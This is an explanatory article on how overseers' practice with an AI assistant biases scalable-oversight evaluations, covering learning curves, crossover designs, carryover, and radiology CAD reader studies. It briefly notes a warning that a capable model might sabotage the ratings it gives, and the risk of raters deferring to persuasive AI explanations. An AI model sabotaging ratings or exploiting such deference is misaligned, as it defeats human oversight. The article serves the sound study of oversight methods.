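# How overseer familiarization with an AI assistant biases oversight evaluations

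## What is an oversight evaluation, and what counts as familiarization?

An oversight evaluation measures how well people judge the work of an AI system, or the answers to hard questions, under a given method of assistance. The person who judges is the overseer. In most of these studies the help comes from another AI system, the assistant. Suppose two teams evaluate the same assistant on the same task, checking whether a chatbot's sentences are true. The first team gives its overseers a five-minute introduction. They judge 70% of the sentences correctly alone and 74% with the assistant, a gain of four percentage points. The second team has its overseers practice with the assistant for a week before it measures anything. They score 72% alone and 82% with the assistant, a gain of ten points. Neither team has made a mistake, but their estimates of how much the assistant helps are different.

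Those figures are invented, but something similar happened at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers check sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot, and looked closely at 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. On these, workers averaged 67.3% accuracy unaided and 73.3% when they could see the search results and quotations the fact-checker had collected. The team later ran a new wave with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1% this time, and the same assistance produced no detectable improvement. Unlike in the invented case, the more practiced group gained less from assistance.

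### Why overseers need help

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward the outputs they prefer. If people cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training produces models that merely sound truthful (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). Judging is also getting harder, because each new generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*).

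On the full DeepMind set of 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker agreed with the reference labels 87.7% of the time, while individual workers did so 75.1% of the time. Human checking is still useful because people and models make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues collected judgments on 3,957 safety-related items. On 12.7% of them, a committee of three unaided people was right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong. Jain and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model might also sabotage the ratings it gives.

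Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, though DeepMind calls it amplified oversight. Much of the work on it involves giving human overseers an AI assistant, which might critique the output or gather evidence about it. The obvious danger is over-reliance, which means accepting what the assistant offers when it is wrong. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who gets the answer along with a persuasive explanation might defer every time, which could defeat the purpose of having a human rater.

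### What the evaluation measures

To score overseers, researchers need items whose correct answers they already know. They then compare how overseers perform with and without the assistant on comparable items, using either the same people in both conditions or separate groups. Medical researchers call this comparison a reader study when clinicians interpret scans. The oversight gain is performance with the assistant minus performance without it.

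An overseer's performance can be measured in several ways. Accuracy is the share of items that the overseer judges correctly. Sensitivity is the share of faulty items, such as unsafe plans or scans that show a tumor, that the overseer flags. Specificity is the share of sound items that the overseer lets pass. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the overseer rates a randomly chosen faulty item as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. If an overseer only becomes more willing to flag items, sensitivity rises and specificity falls, but AUC should stay about the same.

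Whether an AI assistant appears to improve oversight can depend on the measure used. When Shi and colleagues had people review detailed plans by AI agents, unaided committees caught 89.7% of the unsafe plans. Committees given one of two kinds of AI assistance caught 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the kind, but did better on the safe plans. Sensitivity was therefore lower with assistance, and specificity was higher. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this pattern. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not be the whole cause of the differences.

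Oversight gain is also a more lenient standard than synergy, which is joint performance minus the performance of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. On DeepMind's 280 difficult sentences, the AI alone scored 60.5%, below the unaided workers, so the six-point gain was also six points of synergy. On the full set, the AI alone outperformed unaided workers, and aided workers did not surpass it.

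Across the research literature, the two measures have opposite signs. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to pool 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The same team's earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI and found similar results, with a gain of 0.64 and synergy of −0.23. An assistant can therefore produce a sizable oversight gain even when the human-AI pair does worse than the AI alone.

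Researchers do not all use "synergy" in the same way. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) uses it for the improvement that arises from the joint process itself. The paper's headline figures of 16 and 24 percentage points measure improvement over the person working alone, so they are comparable to other studies' gains, not to Vaccaro's negative numbers.

### Sandwiching, debate and consultancy

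Oversight researchers mostly care about future systems that know more than their overseers. Such systems are hard to experiment on because nobody can check the overseers' verdicts. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts score the result only at the end of each cycle.

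Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early, simplified version of Cotra's scheme at the AI company Anthropic. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The questions either came from specialist exams or were about a story of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. In Cotra's original scheme, participants may work with the model for as long as they like, but they do not learn whether they are succeeding until the experts arrive. Overseers of a superhuman system would have this same kind of familiarity, with ample practice but no knowledge of their results.

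Debate and consultancy are two methods such experiments can test. In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who lacks their information. Each expert has a reason to expose the other's false claims, and the hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, who argues for an assigned answer. Michael and colleagues assigned their consultants the wrong answer half the time, so that the judge could not trust the expert by default. The experts were people in some sessions and GPT-4 in others, and the judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the stories but used language models for all the experts.

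Measuring an oversight gain means comparing help with no help, whereas a study of debate and consultancy compares two forms of help. Familiarity matters in both comparisons. A judge has to learn how to read a debate and how to cross-examine a consultant, and may have had more chance to learn one than the other.

### Familiarization: how much, and of what kind

Familiarization is everything that acquaints overseers with the assistant before measurement: instructions, demonstrations, practice items, feedback and earlier use. It varies in amount and in kind.

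Researchers can measure the amount of familiarization in minutes or in items, but the two do not convert neatly. DeepMind's fact-checkers completed roughly 14 sentences an hour, so an hour of practice there would have covered only about that many items. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which concerns simulating individual evaluators' preferences, describes a modest amount of training, in which 32 professional annotators attended a live video session or watched a recording, then worked through 10 tutorial items. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes far more, with new annotators typically needing one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on held-out exams. That training took place on a labeling platform and presumably taught them more about the task than about the AI.

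Most research involves little familiarization. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro's 2024 review. The typical study had a single session, no practice trials, a median of 30 measured trials and no feedback on whether answers were correct, so its results describe beginners.

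Earlier use is the part of an overseer's total familiarization that researchers control least. Some of the DeepMind workers had also done fact-checking tasks for other teams, and Jain and colleagues list that experience among the reasons later accuracy might have risen. An overseer who already uses a similar chatbot every day also brings habits that tutorial logs don't record.

The simplest kind of familiarization is instruction. The DeepMind workers read a short tutorial and passed a comprehension quiz, and those who would have the assistant also read a warning that it was still learning and could make mistakes. A demonstration, such as a recorded walkthrough, shows someone using the system. Practice without feedback lets overseers try the controls and settle into a routine, but doesn't show them whether their verdicts were right. Practice with outcome feedback gives them the correct answer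 after each item or block. Bowman and colleagues revealed the answer after every question, and Michael and colleagues after every session, whereas Khan and colleagues stopped giving judges feedback after initial training.

Exposure to the assistant's errors needs separate attention because two overseers can have the same practice time, number of items and feedback but see different numbers of errors. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and each overseer practices on ten randomly drawn items, the chance that an overseer sees no errors is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. About a third of the group would therefore begin the measured trials having only seen the assistant succeed. A written warning that the assistant can fail partly makes up for this, but it doesn't tell overseers where the assistant fails.

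### What overseers learn

A person who practices with an assistant can learn the task, how to operate the assistant, and when the assistant is wrong. Bowman and colleagues recorded clear cases of the last two. Participants learned to operate the model better by asking it about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and clearing the conversation in between. They also learned where it made errors, and came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. They probably learned little about the task, because the questions were too varied for one answer to help with the next. At DeepMind, the later wave did better than the earlier one when working without an assistant, which only skill at the task or a change in who took part could explain.

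Riedl and Weidmann give statistical evidence for treating task skill and skill with the assistant as separate. They analyzed 667 people who answered questions alone and then with a language model. A statistical model with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted held-out answers better than a model with a single ability. The highest estimate of the correlation between the two abilities was 0.64, but ability to work alone could not predict at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI.

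Their second ability combines operating the AI with knowing when to doubt it. Another dataset they examined helps separate the two. In that dataset, people received fixed AI recommendations and could not converse with the system, so they had almost nothing to operate, yet they still differed widely in how much they deferred to it. All of these findings are about differences between people at one time. They make it more plausible that practice builds one skill without changing the others, but they do not establish it.

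### Learning and selection

A training phase can raise a group's average score without anyone learning anything, if researchers drop the weaker overseers afterwards. For example, if five of ten overseers score 60% and the other five score 80%, dropping the weaker five raises the average from 70% to 80%. Researchers can't distinguish this selection effect from learning by comparing only the average scores before and after training.

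Oversight studies have removed both weak and strong participants. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with other annotators and for the quality of their explanations. Bowman and colleagues removed two of their ten participants, who far outscored the rest without the model, because keeping them would have broken the premise that participants lack something the model can supply. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to observe cases where assistance fails to help. The DeepMind study did not remove weaker workers, but it compares people who signed up for one wave with people who signed up for a later one. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, which is plausible, but a change in the mix of people would look the same.

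Screening is not necessarily a flaw, because an organization that will examine its own overseers before employing them may want to know how screened people perform. But it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to training and expect the same result from people who had the training without the exam.

### What "bias" means

Bias here has nothing to do with prejudice. It is the gap between the gain a study measures and the gain at the level of familiarity the study is meant to speak about. Write G(f) for the average oversight gain among overseers with familiarity f. Then

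bias = G(f in the study) − G(f in the intended use).

A study has a familiarization bias only relative to an intended use. The two invented teams illustrate this if we assume that their overseers differ only in familiarity. If the assistant is for staff who will use it every day, and a week of practice brings people to roughly their level of familiarity, the five-minute study understates the gain by six points. If it is for volunteers who will each use it once, the week-long study overstates the gain by six points. Recruiting more overseers does not remove this bias, since a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the gain at the wrong level of familiarity.

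The symbol f stands for several aspects of familiarization, not a single number. Two groups that each practiced for an hour may differ in whether they received feedback and in how many of the assistant's errors they saw, so G may also differ between them.

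## How can practice change the measured gain, and in which direction?

Practice changes the measured gain when it changes aided and unaided performance by different amounts. Write A(n) for accuracy with the assistant after n items of practice, and U(n) for accuracy without it. The oversight gain is then

G(n) = A(n) − U(n).

When overseers learn to operate the assistant or to recognize its mistakes, A rises and U should stay about the same, so the gain grows. When they learn the task itself, both rise, and the gain grows if A rises more and shrinks if U rises more.

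### The learning curve

Consider an invented study with separate aided and unaided groups. The unaided overseers judge 62% of items correctly and stay at 62% however many items they do. The aided overseers start at 60%, a little worse than people working alone, because they are still working out how to read the assistant's output. After n items their accuracy is

A(n) = 76 − 16 · exp(−n/40).

A function like this, which gives performance after a certain amount of experience, is a learning curve. It rises steeply at first and flattens out near 76%. The number 40 sets the speed: with every 40 items, the distance left to 76% shrinks to about 37% of what it was. Subtracting the flat 62% gives

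G(n) = 14 − 16 · exp(−n/40),

which is negative for about the first five items and ends up close to 14 points.

Overseers keep learning while researchers test them, so the study's result is the average of this curve over the test items. With p practice items followed by m test items, the average is

mean gain = 14 − 16 · (40/m) · exp(−p/40) · (1 − exp(−m/40)).

For a 30-item test with no practice, the part subtracted from 14 is 11.3, so the mean gain is about 2.7 points. The mean gain rises to about 5.2 points if the overseers do 10 practice items before the test, 9.9 if they do 40, and 13.1 if they do 100. With 100 practice items, exp(−p/40) falls from 1 to 0.08, which reduces the subtracted part to 0.9.

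The measured gain also depends on the length of the test. With no practice but 100 test items instead of 30, the mean gain would be 8.1 points, because most of the items would come after the steep part of the curve. Two teams that give identical instructions and use the same assistant could therefore get mean gains that differ by a factor of three. Within the 30-item test, the gain would average slightly below zero over the first ten items and 5.4 points over the last ten.

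Real tools can also start out worse than what they replace. In *One-Handed Touch-Typing on a QWERTY Keyboard*, Matias, MacKenzie and Buxton (1996) had touch-typists learn to type with one hand on half a keyboard. The typists needed three to four hours of practice to exceed hunt-and-peck speed, and about eight hours to reach half their two-handed speed. In an evaluation that stopped after an hour, the new technique would have been slower than hunt-and-peck.

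The invented result depends heavily on the assumption that unaided accuracy stays flat. If 100 practice items also raised the unaided group's accuracy to 68%, and the aided curve stayed the same, the gain after practice would be 7.1 points instead of 13.1. A larger rise in unaided accuracy could eliminate the gain, which is one possible explanation for why the gain disappeared in DeepMind's later wave of fact-checkers.

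Separate groups also need comparable practice on the task. Suppose the aided group does 20 practice items while the unaided group starts the test immediately, and that this practice raises scores by four points with or without the assistant. The difference between the groups then includes four points that come from practice rather than from the assistant. Researchers can easily make this mistake because only the group using the assistant seems to need a tutorial.

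### When the same people do both conditions

Many researchers have each person work both with and without the assistant, which psychologists call a within-subjects design and medical researchers call a crossover trial. This design is attractive because comparing each person with themselves removes most of the variation caused by wide differences in ability. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalyzed a survey experiment that asked 453 people about government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". Using both answers from each person gave a standard error of 0.033, compared with 0.070 using first answers alone.

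The drawback is that one session has to come after the other. Let μ be average unaided accuracy in the first session and τ the true gain, meaning the gain that separate groups would show if each did only one session. Three other quantities affect the results:

- The period effect, π, is the change from the first session to the second that would happen whichever condition came first. It can be positive or negative. A glossary in McGraw Hill's *Research Methods in Psychology* describes practice effects as the sum of positive factors, such as familiarity with the task, and negative ones, such as boredom.
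- λ_U is the carryover from an unaided first session into the aided session that follows.
- λ_A is the carryover from an aided first session into the unaided session that follows.

Carryover is an effect of one condition that persists into the next. For each order, average accuracy is then as follows.

| Order | First session | Second session | Aided minus unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided first | μ | μ + τ + π + λ_U | τ + π + λ_U |
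| Aided first | μ + τ | μ + π + λ_A | τ − π − λ_A |

The period effect adds to the measured gain when the aided session comes second and subtracts from it when the aided session comes first. If everyone works unaided first, as in some studies of image readers, researchers cannot distinguish the assistant's help from the benefit of a second session. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, give the example of people who solve problems first in silence and then with music. They may do better with music because they now know the problem format, or worse because they are tired, even if the music has no effect.

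The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which researchers assign people at random to one order or the other. Averaging the two differences gives

½[(τ + π + λ_U) + (τ − π − λ_A)] = τ + (λ_U − λ_A)/2.

The period effect has gone, but half of the difference between the two carryovers remains.

In a hypothetical example, let μ = 62, τ = 10, π = 2, λ_U = 0 and λ_A = 6. The unaided-first group scores 62% and then 74% with the assistant, a difference of 12 points. The aided-first group scores 72% with the assistant and then 70% without it, a difference of two points. The average of the two differences is seven points, three below the true gain. The aided-first group might have learned from the assistant's critiques which errors to look for, and then found them without help. The assistant would have taught them something useful, but the measured gain would be smaller because their unaided score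 rose.

The groups should also be the same size, or researchers should average within each order before averaging across the two orders. If two thirds of the overseers in this example worked unaided first and the researchers averaged everyone's difference together, they would get 8.7 points. This is closer to ten only because the leftover period effect and the smaller share of aided-first overseers happen to offset some of the carryover bias.

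### Why balancing the order can fail

Liu and Zhang derive the same result in a more general model, where the assistant's effect and the carryover may differ from person to person. Balancing the order works if the average carryover is the same in both orders, even if it isn't zero. Penn State's *Disadvantages*, a lesson in an online statistics course, likewise explains that only differential carryover distorts a crossover comparison. If the first session adds four points to the second whether or not it used the assistant, those four points act like a period effect and cancel out.

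In an oversight evaluation there is little reason to expect equal carryover. An overseer who works alone practices searching for errors, while one who works with an assistant may read dozens of explanations of errors, or may mostly learn which buttons to press. Ho and Min point out that researchers often cannot verify in advance that carryover will be equal. A two-session crossover also never puts anyone in the same condition twice, so it doesn't directly show how people would have done if they had stayed in one condition.

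Asymmetric skill transfer occurs when learning in one condition helps or hinders performance in the next by an amount that depends on which came first. MacKenzie, in *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs*, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by E. C. Poulton and P. R. Freeman. He advises using a separate group for each condition if there is any sign that such transfer might occur. In the 1970s Poulton warned against within-subjects designs in general, because exposure to other conditions often alters the effect of the one under study.

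Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, accepted much of the warning. The effect of a condition may depend on the level of practice, and counterbalancing then mixes that effect inseparably with the effect of practice. For example, an assistant that is useful only to people who already know the task would look better in the second session than in the first. In the notation above, that extra benefit would be part of λ_U.

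But Greenwald argued that separate groups are not always the standard of validity. A person who sees only one condition is also in a particular context, and the better design is the one whose context resembles the setting researchers want to draw conclusions about. If an organization's overseers will alternate between aided and unaided work, any carryover between the two is part of normal operation, and a study with separate groups would measure a situation that would not occur there.

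Carryover more often makes a treatment look too weak than too strong, according to the handbook of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. As *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains, a drug that is still working when the patient switches to a placebo makes the placebo look effective. Similarly, an assistant that teaches overseers the task improves their later unaided performance, which makes the measured gain from the assistant too small.

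The bias can also make the measured gain too large. Suppose overseers who start with the assistant stop searching for errors themselves, and then do worse than newcomers once it is removed. If λ_A is −6 instead of 6 and everything else stays the same, the aided-first group shows a difference of 14 points, and the average of the two orders is 13 instead of 7. *Asymmetrical Transfer* (1983), on drug experiments, likewise warns that a measured effect can be smaller or larger than the real one. It suggests causes that include practice and the adoption of learning strategies, both of which are plausible in oversight.

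Even if carryover is perfectly equal, counterbalancing recovers only τ, the gain for people with the amount of experience that one session provides. This may differ from the gain for experienced users. If the overseers in each order were beginners on the learning curve above and did 30 items per session, τ would be 2.7 points, and balancing the order would not bring it closer to the 13.1 points that practiced overseers gain.

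### Testing for unequal carryover

Researchers can check their own data for unequal carryover by comparing the gain from aid in each session. In the invented example, aided overseers beat unaided ones by ten points in the first session (72% against 62%) but by only four in the second (74% against 70%). The change of −6 equals λ_U − λ_A. MacKenzie suggests checking whether the groups that followed different orders also differ in their overall averages, which amounts to the same test when there are two conditions. In the example, the unaided-first group averages 68% and the aided-first group 71%.

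The test for carryover compares different people, so it lacks the crossover's precision. In the survey about welfare, Liu and Zhang calculate that the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a treatment effect of 0.20 points on a three-point scale, even using first answers alone. For the same chance of detecting a difference in carryover, the difference had to be 0.34 points. When Liu and Zhang subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone in one order, the test still found no significant difference.

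For a long time, researchers combined both sessions if the test found no significant carryover, and otherwise kept only the first session. Cochrane calls this two-step procedure discredited, partly because a significant result may only mean that the groups differed from the start. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95% of repeated studies. Using figures based on the welfare survey, Liu and Zhang show that the procedure's interval did so 92.4% of the time when there was no difference in carryover, and as little as 43.3% of the time when there was a difference of 0.19 points.

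A larger sample does not solve this problem either. In the invented example, it would only narrow the interval around seven points. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only the first session, provided they decide to do so before they see the results. They then have an ordinary comparison of separate groups, which has a larger standard error.

Liu and Zhang recommend keeping the crossover, using knowledge of the subject to argue that any difference in carryover is small, and reporting how large that difference would have to be to overturn the conclusion. For example, if the combined estimate is six standard errors from zero, the difference would have to be at least 1.35 times the estimate to make the result nonsignificant. If that estimate is a gain of seven points, λ_U would have to exceed λ_A by about 9.4 points.

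That is reassuring about whether an assistant helps, but less so about how much. Across eight published papers in the social sciences, Liu and Zhang found that the estimated difference in carryover averaged 35% of the combined effect, ignoring its sign. A difference of that size would make a measured gain of seven points wrong by about 1.2 points. In five of the eight papers, the difference made the combined estimate too small. Oversight tasks may well have larger differences, because overseers can learn a skill in the first session, whereas someone answering a question about welfare has much less to learn.

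### What a washout interval removes

In drug trials, the standard defense against carryover is a washout, an interval between treatments that lets the first one wear off. The Penn State lesson suggests waiting, for example, at least five times the drug's half-life, the time it takes for the concentration in the blood to halve. It also notes that a washout may fail if the first treatment changed the patient permanently, and gives educational tests as an example, because people may keep what they learned.

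Studies of medical images use washouts mainly for a different purpose, to reduce the influence of having seen an image before when clinicians interpret it a second time. In *Do physicians remember cases?*, Brunyé, Konold and colleagues explain this use. *Validation of digital microscopy*, a review of studies in which pathologists examine the same tissue on glass slides and on a screen, found intervals ranging from a few days to many months.

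Readers remember individual images, but unreliably. *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations* (2011) found a memory effect when readers saw the same images again after a short interval, and they were better at recognizing images with striking abnormalities. In *Memory for Previously Viewed Radiographs and the Effect of Prior Knowledge* (2013), readers could tell old images from new ones with 60.7% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. A longer interval should weaken these memories. Using different items in the two sessions avoids the problem altogether, as long as the sets are equally difficult.

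Skill gained through practice can partly survive a break of a month or more. *Detecting cervical esophagus with ultrasound on healthy voluntaries* followed 32 people learning to find the upper esophagus on an ultrasound scan. Their median time fell from 20.4 seconds on the first attempt to 5.0 on the tenth. When 29 of them came back one to two months later, they needed 13.8 seconds on the first attempt and 8.5 on the second, compared with 19.6 on the second attempt at the original workshop. They had lost some speed, but they were still faster than beginners and regained most of what they had lost within a few tries.

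*Training peripheral vision to read* found that people trained to read with their peripheral vision kept the skill for at least three months, with some decline. Five others who trained once a month kept nearly all of it. Overseers who use a similar chatbot at home between sessions may be getting equivalent practice.

A washout therefore reduces carryover from skill without removing it. Suppose a month's gap lowers λ_A in the invented example from six points to four and changes nothing else. The average measured gain across the two orders rises from seven points to eight, still two points short of the true gain. Greenwald makes the general point that separating conditions in time helps only to the extent that their effects are not permanent.

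### Ceilings, fatigue and novelty

Practice can also change the gain when everyone gets the same amount. Accuracy usually has a ceiling, if only because some items are ambiguous. People near the ceiling have little room to improve. Suppose the ceiling is 80%, unaided overseers score 62% and aided ones score 76%. If task practice closes a quarter of the distance to the ceiling in both conditions, unaided accuracy rises to 66.5% and aided accuracy to 77%, so the gain falls from 14 points to 10.5. More generally, if practice closes a fraction c of the remaining distance in both conditions, the new gain is (1 − c) times the old one.

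*Quantification of practice effects in a self-administered online cognitive pre-screening test* found that participants whom an algorithm had classed as cognitively impaired improved a good deal when they repeated the test, by up to four more correct items in its logic section. Participants classed as normal started higher, and their number of correct items changed little. Regression to the mean could explain part of this difference if some people were classed as impaired partly because of an unusually bad first attempt. The study also does not compare aided with unaided work, so it supports only the assumption that people with less room to improve gain less from practice.

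Fatigue acts in the opposite direction from learning and can set in during a single session. In *Short Italian Wilkins Rate of Reading Test for repeated-measures designs*, people read a series of passages aloud as fast as they could. Their speed improved slightly at first, leveled off from the third reading, and had fallen noticeably by the thirteenth. The period effect might therefore be positive in a short oversight evaluation and negative in a long one. If the period effect π is −3 points and there is no carryover, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 7 when everyone works unaided first and as 13 when everyone works aided first.

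The effect of novelty is harder to predict. A new assistant may make people curious and attentive, so that they check its output more carefully than they would after a month. If that extra care adds three points to aided accuracy in the first session and then wears off, a one-session study overstates the long-term gain by three points. Unfamiliarity could also make people ignore good advice, in which case the study would understate the gain. Having the same people do both conditions may add further bias. Greenwald warns that people who notice what the experimenter is varying may form theories about its effect and act on them. An overseer who has just worked alone will notice that an assistant has appeared, and may try harder to show that it helps.

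Several of these biases can be present at once, so a study can understate the gain even when its fixed order favors the assistant. Suppose beginners on the learning curve above work unaided first and improve by two points between sessions because they know the task better. Their measured gain is 4.7 points, which is the 2.7 they would otherwise show plus two from the fixed order. If the assistant is for people with 100 items of experience, whose gain is 13.1 points, the study understates the gain by 8.4 points.

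The table below gives the direction of each bias on its own, assuming the assistant helps. A plus sign means the measured gain is larger than the gain at the intended level of familiarity, and a minus sign means it is smaller.

| Situation | Sign of the bias | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works unaided first and improves with practice | + | The aided session benefits from the earlier one (π + λ_U) |
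| Everyone works aided first and improves with practice | − | The unaided session benefits from the earlier one (−π − λ_A) |
| Balanced orders; the aided session teaches more that carries over | − | λ_A is larger than λ_U |
| Balanced orders; overseers come to depend on the assistant | + | λ_A is negative |
| Only the aided group practices the task | + | The difference includes task skill |
| Only the unaided group practices the task | − | Task skill hides part of the assistant's help |
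| Beginners stand in for experienced users of the assistant | − | Aided accuracy is still rising |
| Overseers have more task practice than the intended users, and aided accuracy is near the ceiling | − | Unaided accuracy has more room to rise |
| Fatigue; everyone works unaided first | − | The aided session suffers |
| Fatigue; everyone works aided first | + | The unaided session suffers |
| Novelty makes overseers more careful with the assistant; the intended use is long-term | + | The extra care wears off |
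| Novelty makes overseers ignore good advice; the intended use is long-term | − | The reluctance wears off |

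## What have studies of image readers shown about training with a computer aid?

Medical imaging is a good place to look for these biases because researchers have long compared clinicians with and without computer aids. In a reader study, several clinicians, called readers, interpret the same images, such as chest radiographs or mammograms, both alone and with the aid. Researchers then check the readings against a reference such as a more detailed scan or a biopsy.

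Many of the aids are computer-aided detection (CAD) systems, which mark places on an image that might show disease. Some of the marks are wrong, so readers have to judge the software's output as well as the image. In some studies, readers interpret each image without the marks, then see the marks and may change their minds. In others, they read all the images either with or without the marks, then return weeks later to read them the other way.

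*Computer-aided Detection of Lung Cancer on Chest Radiographs* (De Hoop, De Boo and colleagues, 2010) could not show that a CAD system helped. This led researchers to suspect that lack of practice was holding readers back. According to a later summary in *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2012), on 59 occasions the software correctly marked a cancer that the reader had missed. Readers dismissed 46 of these marks (78%).

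The team suspected that readers did not know the software well enough to trust it. If so, the study understated how much the software could help experienced users. Alternatively, a correct mark on a faint cancer may look much like a false mark on a harmless shadow. Practice would then help much less, because readers would have little basis for telling the two apart.

### Feedback on the computer's marks

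De Boo and colleagues tested whether feedback would help. Six readers, five of them residents (doctors training in radiology), each interpreted 140 chest radiographs. Fifty-six showed a single nodule, a small spot that can be an early cancer. The readers first rated each radiograph without the software, then saw the software's marks and could change their rating.

The radiographs came in four sets of 35, and each reader took the sets in a different order. After each set, a researcher went through every case with the reader, discussing where the nodules were, which of the software's marks were right, and how the reader had responded.

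Between the first two sets and the last two, average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82 without the software and from 0.78 to 0.84 with it. Using the software therefore raised AUC by 0.02 in both halves. Neither this gain nor the improvement over time was statistically significant. If the improvement over time was real, the readers became better at reading radiographs without becoming better at using the software.

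The other measures also changed little. The gain in sensitivity fell from one percentage point to zero, and the gain in specificity rose from one point to three. Readers dismissed 16 correct marks in each half of the study, while the number of false marks they accepted fell from ten to six. Of the 32 correct marks they dismissed, 25 were on nodules rated hard or very hard to see. This fits the explanation that faint nodules are difficult to tell from false alarms even when the software marks them.

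The readers also had few correct marks to learn from. Across the 140 radiographs, the software marked 32 nodules correctly and made 260 false marks, so about one mark in nine was right. By halfway, a reader had reviewed roughly 16 correct marks and 130 false ones, and could reasonably remain skeptical of the software.

These readers dismissed only 17% of correct marks, compared with 78% in de Hoop's study, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were more willing to accept them. The 17% includes marks on nodules that the readers had already found themselves, while de Hoop's figure covers only cancers that the reader had missed, where accepting the mark meant changing one's mind.

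The experiment had only six readers. The second set counts as part of the "before" period, but readers had already received one round of feedback when they began it, so the experiment compares more feedback with less. Four of the six had also taken part in earlier CAD studies, two of them with the same software. With so few readers, the experiment could have missed a change of a few hundredths in the gain. De Boo and colleagues leave open whether longer training would work better.

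### Longer training in colonography and mammography

Two earlier experiments do not show that training increased the gain, though their results seem more encouraging. In *Computer-aided detection for CT colonography* (2008), Taylor, Burling and colleagues gave six radiologists one day of training in CT colonography, which uses CT scans to look for polyps in the bowel. The radiologists then read 20 patients' scans with CAD software. The share of polyps they found was 18 percentage points higher than when they had read the same scans before training.

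The team's earlier conference abstract, *Reader Performance Using CT Colonography Computer-assisted Reader Software* (2005), explains that the radiologists used the software both before and after the training, so the 18-point rise was in their sensitivity with the software. Neither account reports how they would have done without it after training. If their unaided sensitivity also rose by 18 points, the software helped them no more after training than before.

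That is a realistic possibility because the course mainly taught the task. Its five short lectures and five hours at a workstation covered colonography in general. The radiologists had no previous training in colonography but had already used the software on 120 cases, without feedback, so they had more experience with the tool than with the task.

Some of the improvement also came from a greater willingness to report polyps. The median number of false positives rose from 2.5 to 5.5 per 20 scans, and the median reading time from 9.3 to 17.1 minutes. Even after training, the radiologists missed many polyps that the software had marked. The software marked 55% of the smallest polyps, 67% of the medium ones and 89% of the largest. The trained radiologists, who could see those marks, found 23%, 51% and 74%.

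Burling later saw the same problem among radiographers, the staff who usually take the scans. In AuntMinnie's *Radiographers perform VC with CAD -- and controversy*, Burling reports that they rejected three large polyps the software had identified, and asks whether readers need training specifically in using CAD, which could not be determined from the one-day course.

The mammography experiment lasted longer. De Boo and colleagues report that *CAD-Aided Mammogram Training* (Luo, Qian and Romilly, 2005) found significant increases in sensitivity, specificity and AUC after four weeks of training. This is better evidence of skill than Taylor's result, because readers cannot raise both sensitivity and specificity just by flagging more. But De Boo's summary does not separate aided from unaided performance, so it does not establish that the aid's benefit grew.

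De Boo and colleagues suggest that readers can quickly learn to use an aid for well-defined lesions such as bowel polyps, but need longer for faint ones such as those on mammograms. This would explain why one day of training was enough for colonography, while feedback on 105 radiographs was not enough for lung nodules. But of the three experiments, only theirs is known to have measured the gain both before and after training, so the apparent disagreement could arise only because the researchers measured different things.

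### Giving the aid credit for self-study

Training can also distort the measured gain from an aid when it takes place between the unaided and aided tests. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 26 doctors with less than a year of thyroid ultrasound experience judged whether thyroid lumps were benign or malignant.

The doctors watched a five-minute lecture and took a first test on 120 ultrasound images. They then spent an average of 222 minutes studying 3,000 other images, each labeled with the correct diagnosis. They repeated the test immediately afterwards, then took it a third time with an AI program that estimated the probability of cancer. The table gives their average accuracy.

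| Readers | First test | After self-study | With AI | AI minus first test | AI minus second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 68.0% | 71.2% | 75.8% | 7.8 points | 4.6 points |
| 18 radiology residents | 69.9% | 74.2% | 77.1% | 7.2 points | 2.9 points |
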